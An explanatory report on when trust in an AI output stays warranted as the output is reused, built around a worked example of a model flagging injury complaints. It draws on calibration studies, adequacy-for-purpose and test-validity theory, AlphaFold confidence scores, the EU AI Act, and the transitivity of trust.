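# Trust in AI outputs and whether it carries over to later uses

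## What it means to trust an AI output and to build on it

People reuse much of what AI systems produce. A summary goes into a briefing, a label into a spreadsheet, or a function into a larger program, and the people who work with the briefing or the program may never have seen the AI system. Research on trust in AI mostly studies the simplest case, in which one person decides whether to accept one answer, rather than the harder case in which someone later relies on that answer because someone else already did.

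In this report, an output is anything an AI system produces that someone or something else can use, such as an answer, label, summary, figure, piece of code or action. A downstream use is any later step that takes an output as its input or premise, whether a person, a program or another AI system carries it out. A handoff is the point where an output passes from the step that produced it to the step that uses it.

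### The complaint letters

Suppose a company receives 2,000 complaint letters, 100 of which report an injury. To find them, the company uses a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write text). The model correctly flags 90 of them but also mistakenly flags 95 of the other 1,900 letters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reports an injury | 90 | 10 | 100 |
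| Letter reports none | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

The model is therefore right on 1,895 of the 2,000 letters, or 94.75%. An analyst pastes the flags into a table as a column. A colleague turns the column into a percentage for a report. The 185 flags in 2,000 letters make 9.25%, while the true share is 5%. At the third handoff, a committee whose members have not read any of the letters or seen the flags cites the percentage to support its decision on next year's safety budget.

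The company would normally have only an estimate from a checked sample, or a test result from whoever sold it the model, because somebody would have to read every letter to fill in the full table of counts.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust

Accuracy is how often outputs are right. The 94.75% figure describes the flags on these letters as a group and can't be used to tell which individual flags are right.

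Confidence is what the system states or signals about its chance of being right. It can be a number written beside the answer, a probability computed inside the model, or just the tone of the answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated model flags fifty letters as reporting an injury, each with 80% confidence, about forty of them should report one.

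Language models often fall short of this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess would be within a given number of years of the truth. For the narrowest margin, one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the chance was 9.6% according to life tables. On the easy sets, most of the models were underconfident.

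Those models are old by now, but newer ones have the problem too, to varying degrees. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated except where the audit buried the evidence, which made it mildly overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its mean stated chance was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Some of that gap probably comes from the selection, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will pick many it has misjudged. But a user who assigns tasks based on the model's own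 estimates makes the same selection.

A model can also be accurate without being well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence because its score and the best score both round to 0.103, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Stronger evidence is that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, some of them despite reasonable accuracy. A human volunteer who got only 70.5% of the questions right also scored 0.105, almost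 level with Gemini, because the volunteer tended to state lower confidence on the questions they got wrong.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence figures can be unsuitable for some tasks. If a model attached 94.75% confidence to each of its 2,000 decisions on the complaint letters, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures would not help a clerk decide which letters to reread. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that an uncertainty signal can suit one job and fail at another. Sorting items for review requires a signal that ranks them well, while a program that accepts or rejects outputs automatically needs a stable threshold.

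The standard account of trust in engineering psychology comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as the user's attitude, an expectation that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to the result. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from this attitude. In one of the review's examples, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, but the crew kept relying on it and did not step in. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

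How much people say they trust an AI can differ a good deal from how they act on its outputs. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict which of 15 university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. The trust people reported correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the advice (*r* = 0.25). The stakes were imaginary, and agreement is an imperfect measure, since a person may have reached the same prediction without the advice. Still, a survey of attitudes would be a poor guide to what people do with an output. From here on, trust means what a user does in reliance on an output. The committee trusts the 9.25% if it uses that figure to set the budget, however its members feel about AI.

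Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out the view, which goes back to Annette Baier's work of 1986, that trusting someone means relying on their good will. A machine has no good will, so on this view people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. The objection matters for questions about betrayal or blame, but it makes little difference to whether a percentage is sound enough to support a budget, because that question involves only reliance.

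People also misjudge how much to rely on AI outputs. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read models' answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates were worse calibrated than the models' own confidence, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Someone who receives an output secondhand usually has less information for judging it than those participants had.

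### When trust is warranted

Warranted trust is reliance that matches how reliable the output is for the use made of it. The idea of a match comes from Lee and See, who plot a person's trust against what the automation can do. Where trust exceeds capability they speak of overtrust, which leads to misuse; where it falls short, of distrust, which leads people to reject help that they could have had. (They call the match "calibration" as well, a wider sense of the word than the one above.)

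They think trust should not only match capability on average but also change when capability changes, and that it should apply to a particular function at a particular time rather than to the system as a whole. A clerk with this kind of trust might accept the model's flags on typed letters, reread the handwritten ones, and check both again after a software update.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties trust to an explicit "contract", which states what the system is supposed to do and in what circumstances. On this account, trusting a system means believing that it will keep a particular contract and accepting the risk that it will not. For example, the model could keep the contract "most letters about injuries get a flag" while breaking the contract "the number of flags equals the number of injuries".

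They also call a system trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract, and a person's trust warranted only if that capability causes the trust. At least in principle, this can be tested by measuring how much someone relies on the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If the reliance doesn't change, something other than the system's capability was causing it. In their example, a user trusts a system because its interface is polished. The user will often be right, because well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but would go on trusting the system if the model got worse.

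A person can rely on an output to exactly the right degree by luck. That trust is warranted under the definition that requires only a match, but not under the causal definition. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits the system, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and that a person can have either without the other. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, emphasize justification. They argue that reliance may track correctness and still lack adequate grounds, and they want systems to signal their limits, let users inspect and contest outputs, and treat users as people with knowledge of their own.

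For a single use, the match protects the user, and this report uses it as the definition. Over several uses, the evidence matters more than it first seems to, because a match reached by luck may not last when the model, the letters or the purpose changes.

Inherited trust is reliance on an output because someone accepted it earlier, without a fresh assessment. The committee's trust in the 9.25% is inherited. This is not unusual or careless in itself. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession, and Jacovi and colleagues allow that an expert's opinion of a system can give non-experts warranted trust in it. But Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust is harder to pass for people further from the model's original output. If the company switched to a worse model tomorrow, the analyst might notice strange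 flags. The committee would get a percentage that looked just like the old one, and its reliance would change only if someone working closer to the letters noticed the problem and passed on the information.

### Three questions about a later use

Whether trust in an output is still justified at a later step can be split into three questions.

The evidence for an output may not cover a new use. Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust based on a test is trust in the test itself, and that the test cases have to resemble the cases in which people will rely on the system. For example, someone may have checked how well the flags find letters that deserve a quick reply, while the committee uses them to measure how common injuries are.

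That evidence may not reach the person who relies on the output. The analyst may know that the model was unsure about forty letters, but the column in the table may hold only "yes" and "no". Someone who makes a decision from the table then can't see that the model was unsure.

Later events can add to the evidence for an AI output or weaken it. A clerk who rereads a sample of the flags adds to it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives an example of the evidence weakening. An AI agent helping a woman renew her passport checks her draft application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The recorded check is still true of the draft the agent checked, but relying on it to submit the edited draft is unjustified. The paper therefore separates the reliability of a claim from the justification for a step that uses it.

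Either of two simple answers would make all three questions unnecessary. The first is that a good output is good anywhere, because copying the flags from the table into the report does not make them less accurate, and an organisation that could never build on finished work would get little done. The second is that every use needs a fresh check, because whoever acts on an output then knows what supports it without depending on the memory or diligence of the people who handled it earlier.

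## Why trust earned for one use may not hold for another

There is a four-step argument that an output's quality depends on its use, so an output that is good for one use may not be good for another.

1. Warranted trust in an output rests on evidence of how well outputs like it have performed.
2. Somebody gathered that evidence on a particular task and a particular population of cases, and judged the results against a particular tolerance for error.
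3. A new use changes at least one of these.
4. The evidence may therefore not support the new use.

The third step is close to a definition, since a use that changed none of them would be the old use. The word "may" in the fourth step matters more, because the argument doesn't show that trust fails whenever a use changes. If the model did well on March's letters, it will probably do well on April's. But whoever carries the trust over needs a reason to think the change makes no difference, and the output's general accuracy is not such a reason. Fitness for use is whether an output is good enough for one particular purpose, and the complaint letters show how much it can differ from accuracy.

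### One column of flags, three uses

The flags are good for choosing which letters to read. A clerk who reads only the 185 flagged letters finds 90 of the 100 injuries and skips more than nine-tenths of the pile. The 95 false alarms take some time to read. Missing ten injuries is probably acceptable if the clerk is deciding whom to call back first, but probably not if the company has promised to investigate every injury.

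A flag on an individual letter is right 49% of the time (90 out of 185). That is far better than picking a letter at random, but if the company apologised to every flagged customer, most of the apologies would go to people who hadn't reported an injury. A missing flag is much more reliable, because 1,805 of the 1,815 unflagged letters (99.4%) report no injury.

As a count, the flags give 9.25% where the truth is 5%. Errors in a count can cancel, because a missed injury lowers the total and a false alarm raises it. Here they don't, and the total is 85 too high. Imagine a cruder model that misses 60 injuries and raises 60 false alarms. It gets 94% of the letters right, slightly fewer than the first model, and it makes a terrible reading list because it finds only 40 injuries. Yet its count is exact. Which model is better depends on what the company wants from it. (With a hand-checked sample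 the company could correct the first model's count, a method that belongs to a later section.)

### When the letters change

Now suppose the company bought the model because of a test the seller ran on 300 letters, 100 of which reported an injury. The model found 90 of those and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 200. The table compares this test with the company's own letters and with a later year in which only 1% of 2,000 letters report an injury.

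| | True share | Flagged share | Accuracy | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's test | 33.3% | 33.3% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Company's letters | 5% | 9.25% | 94.75% | 49% |
| Later year | 1% | 5.85% | 94.95% | 15% |

In all three rows, the model flags 90% of the letters that report an injury and 5% of those that don't. If *p* is the true share of injury letters, the flagged share is 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), and the chance that a flag is right is 0.9*p* divided by that sum. As injuries become rarer, the number of correct flags falls but the number of false alarms hardly changes. Even if nobody reported an injury, the model would flag 100 letters out of 2,000. Accuracy still rises slightly because it mostly reflects the letters that report no injury, which the model handles well.

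In the seller's test, which was honest, the count was perfect and the flags were right nine times in ten. Neither result holds for the company's letters. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions that together allow a test score to stand for performance on new cases: the model must be independent of the test data, the test cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, and there must be enough of them. The seller's sample does not meet the second condition, because it came from a different distribution than the company's letters.

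A committee that compared two years would also be misled. Injuries fall by four-fifths between the last two rows, but the flagged share falls by little more than a third. The drop in percentage points would be nearly right, at 3.4 when the true drop is 4. These figures assume that the model's two error rates stay the same. They may not, because whatever made injuries rarer, such as a new product, could also change how customers write about them.

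### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have worked out the same idea for scientific models, such as the computer simulations used in climate research. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She argues this partly because she worries about overconfidence. If scientists treat a good fit with observations as confirming the model in general, people go on to trust its other results where its simplifications make that trust unwarranted. On an adequacy-for-purpose view, a model's past successes might not be especially relevant to the purpose at hand.

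Parker calls a model adequate in an instance if using it that time achieves the purpose, even by luck, and adequate in a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a storm-surge model for predicting whether the sea along the US coast will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours. In this type of use, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center apply the model with their usual method, on working computers and in a climate like today's. Trust in future outputs requires adequacy in a type of use, which one success doesn't establish.

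For Parker, adequacy depends jointly on the thing represented, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal, so a change in any of these can undo earned trust. Very accurate equations can fail as an explanation because their users can't follow them. A simplification in a model may amplify errors in one team's starting data but do no harm under another team's method. In the letters example, the clerk may know that a flag means "have a look at this", while a committee member takes it to mean "injury".

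Evaluators can sometimes find out whether a model suits a new purpose by trying it on a sample of the new cases. Often that is impossible or undesirable. Parker gives the example of a model that predicts how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a local reactor. Evaluators can test such a model on other materials in other places, but they must allow for the differences. If the test sites have simple terrain and the reactor stands among hills, good results may be only weak evidence that the model suits the reactor.

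*Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) extends the view to data, which brings it closer to AI outputs that end up in tables. In one example, a meteorologist adds up a year of rain-gauge records and gets a total within 8% of the true rainfall. The records are adequate for estimating rainfall to within 10% but not to within 5%. With wind data and a reliable equation for how much rain the wind kept out of the gauge, the same records might meet the stricter standard. So adequacy also depends on what other data and methods the user has.

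According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some models from a recent generation less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

One worry is that this approach asks too much, since evaluators often won't be able to tell whether a model is adequate for the purpose they care about. Parker answers that they can look for an easier purpose that the evidence does support. The committee could do this. The 9.25% figure is too inaccurate to use as an estimate of the injury share, but it is good enough if the budget depends only on whether injuries make up more than a fifth of the letters, because with the model's error rates, a true share of 20% would have produced flags on 22% of the letters.

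Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use it. This seems right about the company. The analyst can't judge the flags for a purpose that nobody has mentioned yet, and the committee knows its purpose but doesn't know the flags. Bokulich and Parker's partial remedy is to keep a record of a dataset's original purpose and later modifications with the dataset. That helps the committee only if the record reaches it and somebody there can interpret it.

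### Validity as a property of a use

Educational and psychological testing reached a similar position through a long dispute over what makes a test valid. In the psychologist Samuel Messick's theory, as *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) summarises it, testers validate the inferences people draw from a score, rather than the test itself. This differs from a common answer, that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. On Messick's theory, a school arithmetic test might support a decision about who needs extra lessons but be useless for choosing an accountant.

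In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) turned this into a working procedure. The tester writes out every inference between the score and its intended use, with the assumptions behind each, then looks for evidence for and against them. Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

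Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to the benchmarks researchers use to score AI models. One is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the collection using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore fairly good evidence of which model is better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Similarly, if the model gave each complaint letter a score, the order might remain useful to a clerk even after a change in the letters had made the percentage unreliable.

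Basing a decision on a score requires justification beyond the score's accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, require that the decision rule reflect the good and bad consequences of acting on it, be fair across subgroups, and have no bad effects on the wider system. Even if the injury percentage were correct, the committee would still have to decide how much worse it is to spend too little on safety than too much.

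*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the justification it needs. For example, an AI system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it can reason about mathematics like a human expert. The paper also warns against discarding a measurement because it can't support the most ambitious claim, when it might support a more modest one.

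Both papers deal mainly with scores that AI models receive. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) instead deals with scores that an AI system gives when it grades written answers, and builds on the testing profession's standards to work out what evidence those scores need. This is closer to the complaint letters, where people interpret the model's own flags.

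### Confidence scores in AlphaFold

The letters are an invented example with a fairly crude output. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is a harder test of the argument because it carefully measures its own reliability. It gives each residue (one amino acid in the protein chain) a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), which estimates how well the predicted distances around that residue would agree with an experimental structure. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that the system's confidence measures are well calibrated.

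Drug researchers, however, usually want to know whether a molecule will bind to the protein. One way to investigate is docking, a computation that tries the molecule in many positions against the structure and scores the fit. Some researchers use pLDDT to decide which structures to dock into. *Artificial Intelligence-based database for prediction of protein structure* describes choosing proteins by their pLDDT for a study that screened about 1,500 approved drugs. *iORandLigandDB*, a database for docking odour molecules into insect receptors, describes its 4,426 predicted structures as fit for further research because most scored above 80. *In Vitro Anticancer Activity and Integrated Multi-Target Computational Analysis* calls scores between 70 and 90 "highly reliable for molecular docking", though its own docking used experimental structures.

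A low score for a predicted structure is a reason not to use it for docking, since a badly predicted structure is a poor place to start. But it is a mistake to treat a high score as a reason to believe the docking result.

*Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery* tested how well docking into AlphaFold structures separates real interactions between compounds and bacterial proteins from false ones. It used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen real interaction above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and docking averaged 0.48. To check whether the predicted structures caused the low score, the researchers repeated the docking of 218 active compounds with experimentally determined structures. The average was 0.46, with individual proteins ranging from 0.25 to 0.69.

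If poor structures had caused the failure, experimental ones should have helped. AlphaFold's structures served about as well as the experimental ones, so trust in them did carry over in one sense, but trust in the answer to the new question did not. In Parker's terms, the structures were inadequate for this purpose under this method, and the sensible response is to improve the docking. A user who looked only at pLDDT would have had no warning, because the score does not measure the quality of the docking step.

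*Towards the accurate modelling of antibody−antigen complexes from sequence using machine learning* examined predicted structures of the epitope, the part of a target molecule to which an antibody attaches. A higher average pLDDT, the confidence score, went with smaller errors in the predicted structure (a correlation of −0.65), as intended. The score's correlation with docking success varied with the docking scenario, and one of the coefficients was only 0.08. Docking worked best with accurate structures, but the confidence score was an unreliable guide to whether it would work.

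AlphaFold's developers use different confidence scores for different questions. In the AlphaFold 3 paper, they compare pLDDT with a measure of local structural accuracy and use another score, ipTM, to judge the interfaces where molecules meet. A confidence score is always calibrated for a particular question, which for pLDDT concerns local distances.

A score can still be informative about something it wasn't designed for. *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* finds that the pLDDT score helps to predict which parts of a protein's backbone are flexible. The evidence for this new use came from comparing the scores with measured differences between proteins in their bound and unbound forms.

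### Truth and use

Someone could object that truth doesn't vary with use. If it's true that a letter reports an injury, it's true for both the clerk and the committee, so a true output should be safe to build on anywhere.

A true statement stays true when it is reused, but people who reuse an output often change the statement. "The model flagged 9.25% of the letters" is true in the analyst's table and would be true in the committee's minutes. "9.25% of the letters report an injury" is a different statement, and it is false. Testing theorists disagree about how to describe such cases. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks that the meaning of a score and the justification for using it are separate concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the profession's official definition,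 which combines interpretation and use. Cizek's separation helps here because it lets us accept that an output is accurate and still ask whether it justifies a decision. But it's easy to accept too much, because calling an output "accurate" already assumes an interpretation of it.

Another problem with the objection is that users can't tell which flags in the column are correct. Each correct flag stays correct when injuries become rarer, but users can rely only on the rate at which flags are right, and that rate falls from 49% to 15%.

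An output also doesn't always have to be true to be useful. Bokulich and Parker describe a rain gauge that reads 35 mm when more rain than that has fallen. The reading is wrong as a measure of rainfall but good enough for deciding whether more than 10 mm fell. Conversely, "between 1% and 15% of the letters report an injury" is true, but the range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

The objection succeeds for some outputs. If a clerk has read a particular letter and confirmed the injury, a later user who relies on exactly that finding doesn't need to worry about error rates across 2,000 letters. The evidence is then about that output rather than a population of similar outputs, so the first step of the argument no longer applies.

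### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies heavily on a counterpart to fitness for use, an AI system's "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. (The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name.) Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers, the organisations that use them, instructions that state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy established by testing, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy.

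Under Article 25, if a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, the deployer counts as the provider from then on, with the provider's duties. Suppose the company used its letter-sorting model to sift job applications. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the company would have to manage the risks, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The original provider would no longer be the provider of that system in law, but would still have to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The burden of producing new evidence falls mainly on whoever changes the use, as it would under the four-step argument.

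Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it delays most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 13 and 25. These obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association).

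Even then, Article 25 will cover only some changes of use. A company that turns a reading list into a count has probably not made its system high-risk, no matter how wrong the count is. The rule also concerns the system's purpose, but the committee never uses the system and only reads a percentage in a report.

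## Whether trust passes along a chain of sources

The committee that cites the 9.25% has never used the model. It trusts the colleague who wrote the report, the colleague trusted the analyst's table, and the analyst trusted the model. If A trusts B and B trusts C, should A trust C? If the answer were always yes, trust would be transitive, as "taller than" is. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C.

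Reliance does pass along a chain in this way. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a philosophical essay, calls it "descriptively transitive". *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) likewise says that if Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol for it, Alice is relying on Carol whether she knows it or not. *Transitive Trust*, a computer science lecture slide from Columbia University, adds that the first party often doesn't know. So the committee already relies on the model, and if the model's count is wrong, the budget may be wrong too. But the committee can be exposed to the model's errors without having any evidence about how common they are, so transitivity fails for warranted reliance.

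### Counterexamples to transitivity

In one of Christianson's examples, Bob takes his car to Carol's garage and gets excellent service. Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and he honestly recommends Carol's. But Carol took such trouble over Bob's car because she fancies him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob's experience gave him good reason to trust Carol with his own car, but not with Alice's. The seller's test of the letter model was likewise sound evidence, but about a different set of cases.

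The best-known argument against the transitivity of trust comes from computer security. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to what they call "unintensional transitivity", where B can add to the things A trusts without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A noticing. They argue that nobody has to accept this, and that supposed proofs of it typically rest on unpalatable logical assumptions.

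Their worry comes from public-key cryptography, where people use published keys to check who sent a message. To do this, they need to learn from someone which key belongs to whom. Organisations called certification authorities vouch for the keys, and may depend on each other. Christianson shows that if trust passes freely among the authorities in a hierarchy, a user who wants one stranger's key ends up trusting every authority in it.

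Christianson also adapts an example from the 1997 paper. Carol keeps a back-up copy of a secret key that belongs to Bob. While Bob is offline, Carol learns that she is about to be shut down for good. She can either broadcast the key, so that Bob will still have it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can get it. Carol knows which Bob would prefer, but Alice doesn't. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob will understand from this that Carol has destroyed the key. Alice, who trusts Bob and knows that he trusts Carol, would think the string was the key.

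One apparent proof that trust is transitive fails, as the example shows, because it assumes that Bob would learn the same thing from Carol's words as Alice does. Suppose Alice would believe whatever Bob believes about the key, and Bob would believe whatever Carol tells him about it. According to the proof, if Carol says what the key is, Alice should believe her, because Bob would have believed her if he had heard. Christianson notices that this proof never uses the assumption that Bob is honest, which suggests that something is wrong.

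People can easily make this mistake with AI outputs. If the analyst labels a column "checked", a colleague who knows the analyst's habits may understand that someone looked for blank cells, but a committee member will probably assume that someone read the letters.

B's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what B thinks of C. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, imagines someone who refuses to climb down a worn old rope in a fire drill but uses the same rope in a real fire. The rope is no stronger in the fire, but the alternative is much worse. Similarly, the analyst may have used the model only because there was no time to read 2,000 letters. A colleague who took that use as a sign that the analyst thought the model accurate would be mistaking the effect of a deadline for a judgement about the model.

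### Trusting a source and trusting its recommendations

A may still have reason to trust C on B's word. Jøsang calls trust "only conditionally transitive" and tries to state the conditions. Suppose Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car. That gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child or her car. But if Alice trusts Bob to recommend a mechanic, and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, she has some reason to take her car to Eric.

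Jøsang distinguishes functional trust, which is trust in someone to do something, from referral trust, which is trust in someone to recommend others who can do it. A chain supports trust in its last member only if the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. What the first member wants from the last must also fall within what each person in between was trusted to recommend others for.

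Alice may trust Bob to do a job but not to recommend someone else for it, or the reverse. For example, an excellent mechanic may be bad at judging other mechanics, while someone who can't change a tyre may be good at it.

The committee's chain looks weaker by this standard. The members may have read the colleague's reports for years, which supports functional trust in the colleague's writing and arithmetic. But they need referral trust in the colleague's choice of data, and the colleague needs referral trust in the analyst's choice of models. Both the members and the colleague may have little evidence to support that trust. The last link also requires the analyst to trust the model to count injuries, but the analyst may have trusted it only to find letters worth reading.

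Security engineers sometimes accept a recommendation as a temporary measure. In *Five Theses on Security Protocols*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Williams (2010) proposed using transitive trust, if at all, only to help people establish trust that isn't transitive, or at a scale where it is likely to work, such as within one company. In the first case, the colleague could rely on the analyst's word at first and then read fifty letters.

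### Discounting an opinion at each link

If trust can pass along a chain, it presumably weakens on the way. Jøsang's subjective logic, a calculus of uncertain beliefs, gives a rule for how much it weakens. It represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers (*b*, *d*, *u*) that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Uncertainty is the part of the opinion that the evidence doesn't settle. For example, (0, 0, 1) is complete ignorance, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) is the confident view that the chances are even.

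In *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006) connect these numbers to evidence. After *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). An opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) about a source therefore corresponds to 16 favourable observations and two unfavourable ones.

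Suppose A's opinion of B's advice is (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) and B's opinion of some claim is (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂). On the standard rule, A's opinion of the claim becomes:

- belief: *b*₁ × *b*₂
- disbelief: *b*₁ × *d*₂
- uncertainty: *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁ × *u*₂

A adopts B's belief and disbelief in proportion to A's belief in B, and the rest becomes uncertainty. If A's trust in B is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and B holds (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), then A's belief is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, disbelief is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. Someone who trusts A at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) repeats the calculation with A's result.

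| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent observations for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's own opinion | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 36 and 2 |
| After one link | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6 and 0.3 |
| After two links | 0.576 | 0.032 | 0.392 | 2.9 and 0.2 |

The rule is severe, as the last column shows. The source's opinion is worth 38 observations, but one handoff to a person who trusts the source fairly well reduces it to about six. People at the end of the chain therefore have less evidence, but the claim doesn't look false to them, because belief stays 18 times as large as disbelief throughout.

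Subjective logic turns an opinion into a single probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate (how common such things are in general) and adding the result to the belief. Suppose the claim is that a particular letter reports an injury, and 5% of letters do. The source's opinion gives a probability of about 90%. This falls to 73% after one link and 60% after two. Over a very long chain it would approach the 5% base rate, so people at the end would do about as well to ignore the report and use the base rate.

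The standard rule treats an untrustworthy source as ignorant. If A thinks B's advice is mostly bad, at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and B's opinion of a claim is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), A ends up with (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is close to no opinion. Jøsang and colleagues also give a rule for a source who tends to say the opposite of the truth. With the same inputs, that rule yields (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), so A mostly believes the reverse of what B says. Jøsang and colleagues doubt that this second rule makes sense over more than two links.

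The third rule from Jøsang and colleagues takes into account how trustworthy people like B usually are. For example, a stranger arrives in a town famous for its honesty and asks the first person she meets about a mechanic. Under the standard rule she learns nothing, because she has no evidence about this person. Under the third rule, if 99% of the townspeople are honest and the person is certain, she becomes 99% sure too. This is closer to how people behave, but it means that someone who knows almost nothing about an adviser can become nearly certain of the advice. A user who trusts an unfamiliar model because "these systems are usually right" is reasoning in the same way. Jøsang and colleagues recommend caution, and suggest applying the rule only to the last link of a chain.

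Numbers calculated for trust along a chain probably don't deserve much weight. Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh (2012), in *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, call all the mathematical operators then proposed for trust transitivity ad hoc, and expect any simple one to predict human trust rather poorly. They suggest treating a recommendation as evidence, and asking how likely the adviser would be to give it if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

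That approach also handles bias better. The model's count of injuries is too high. A committee that discounts the 9.25% becomes less sure of it but gains no reason to prefer 5% to 13%. To correct the figure, the committee needs to know whether the model overcounts or undercounts, and it can't learn that from a general level of trust in the source.

### What philosophers of testimony require

The discounting rule starts from the hearer's opinion of the source. Philosophers who study testimony (which includes any case of one person telling another something) disagree about whether the hearer needs such an opinion.

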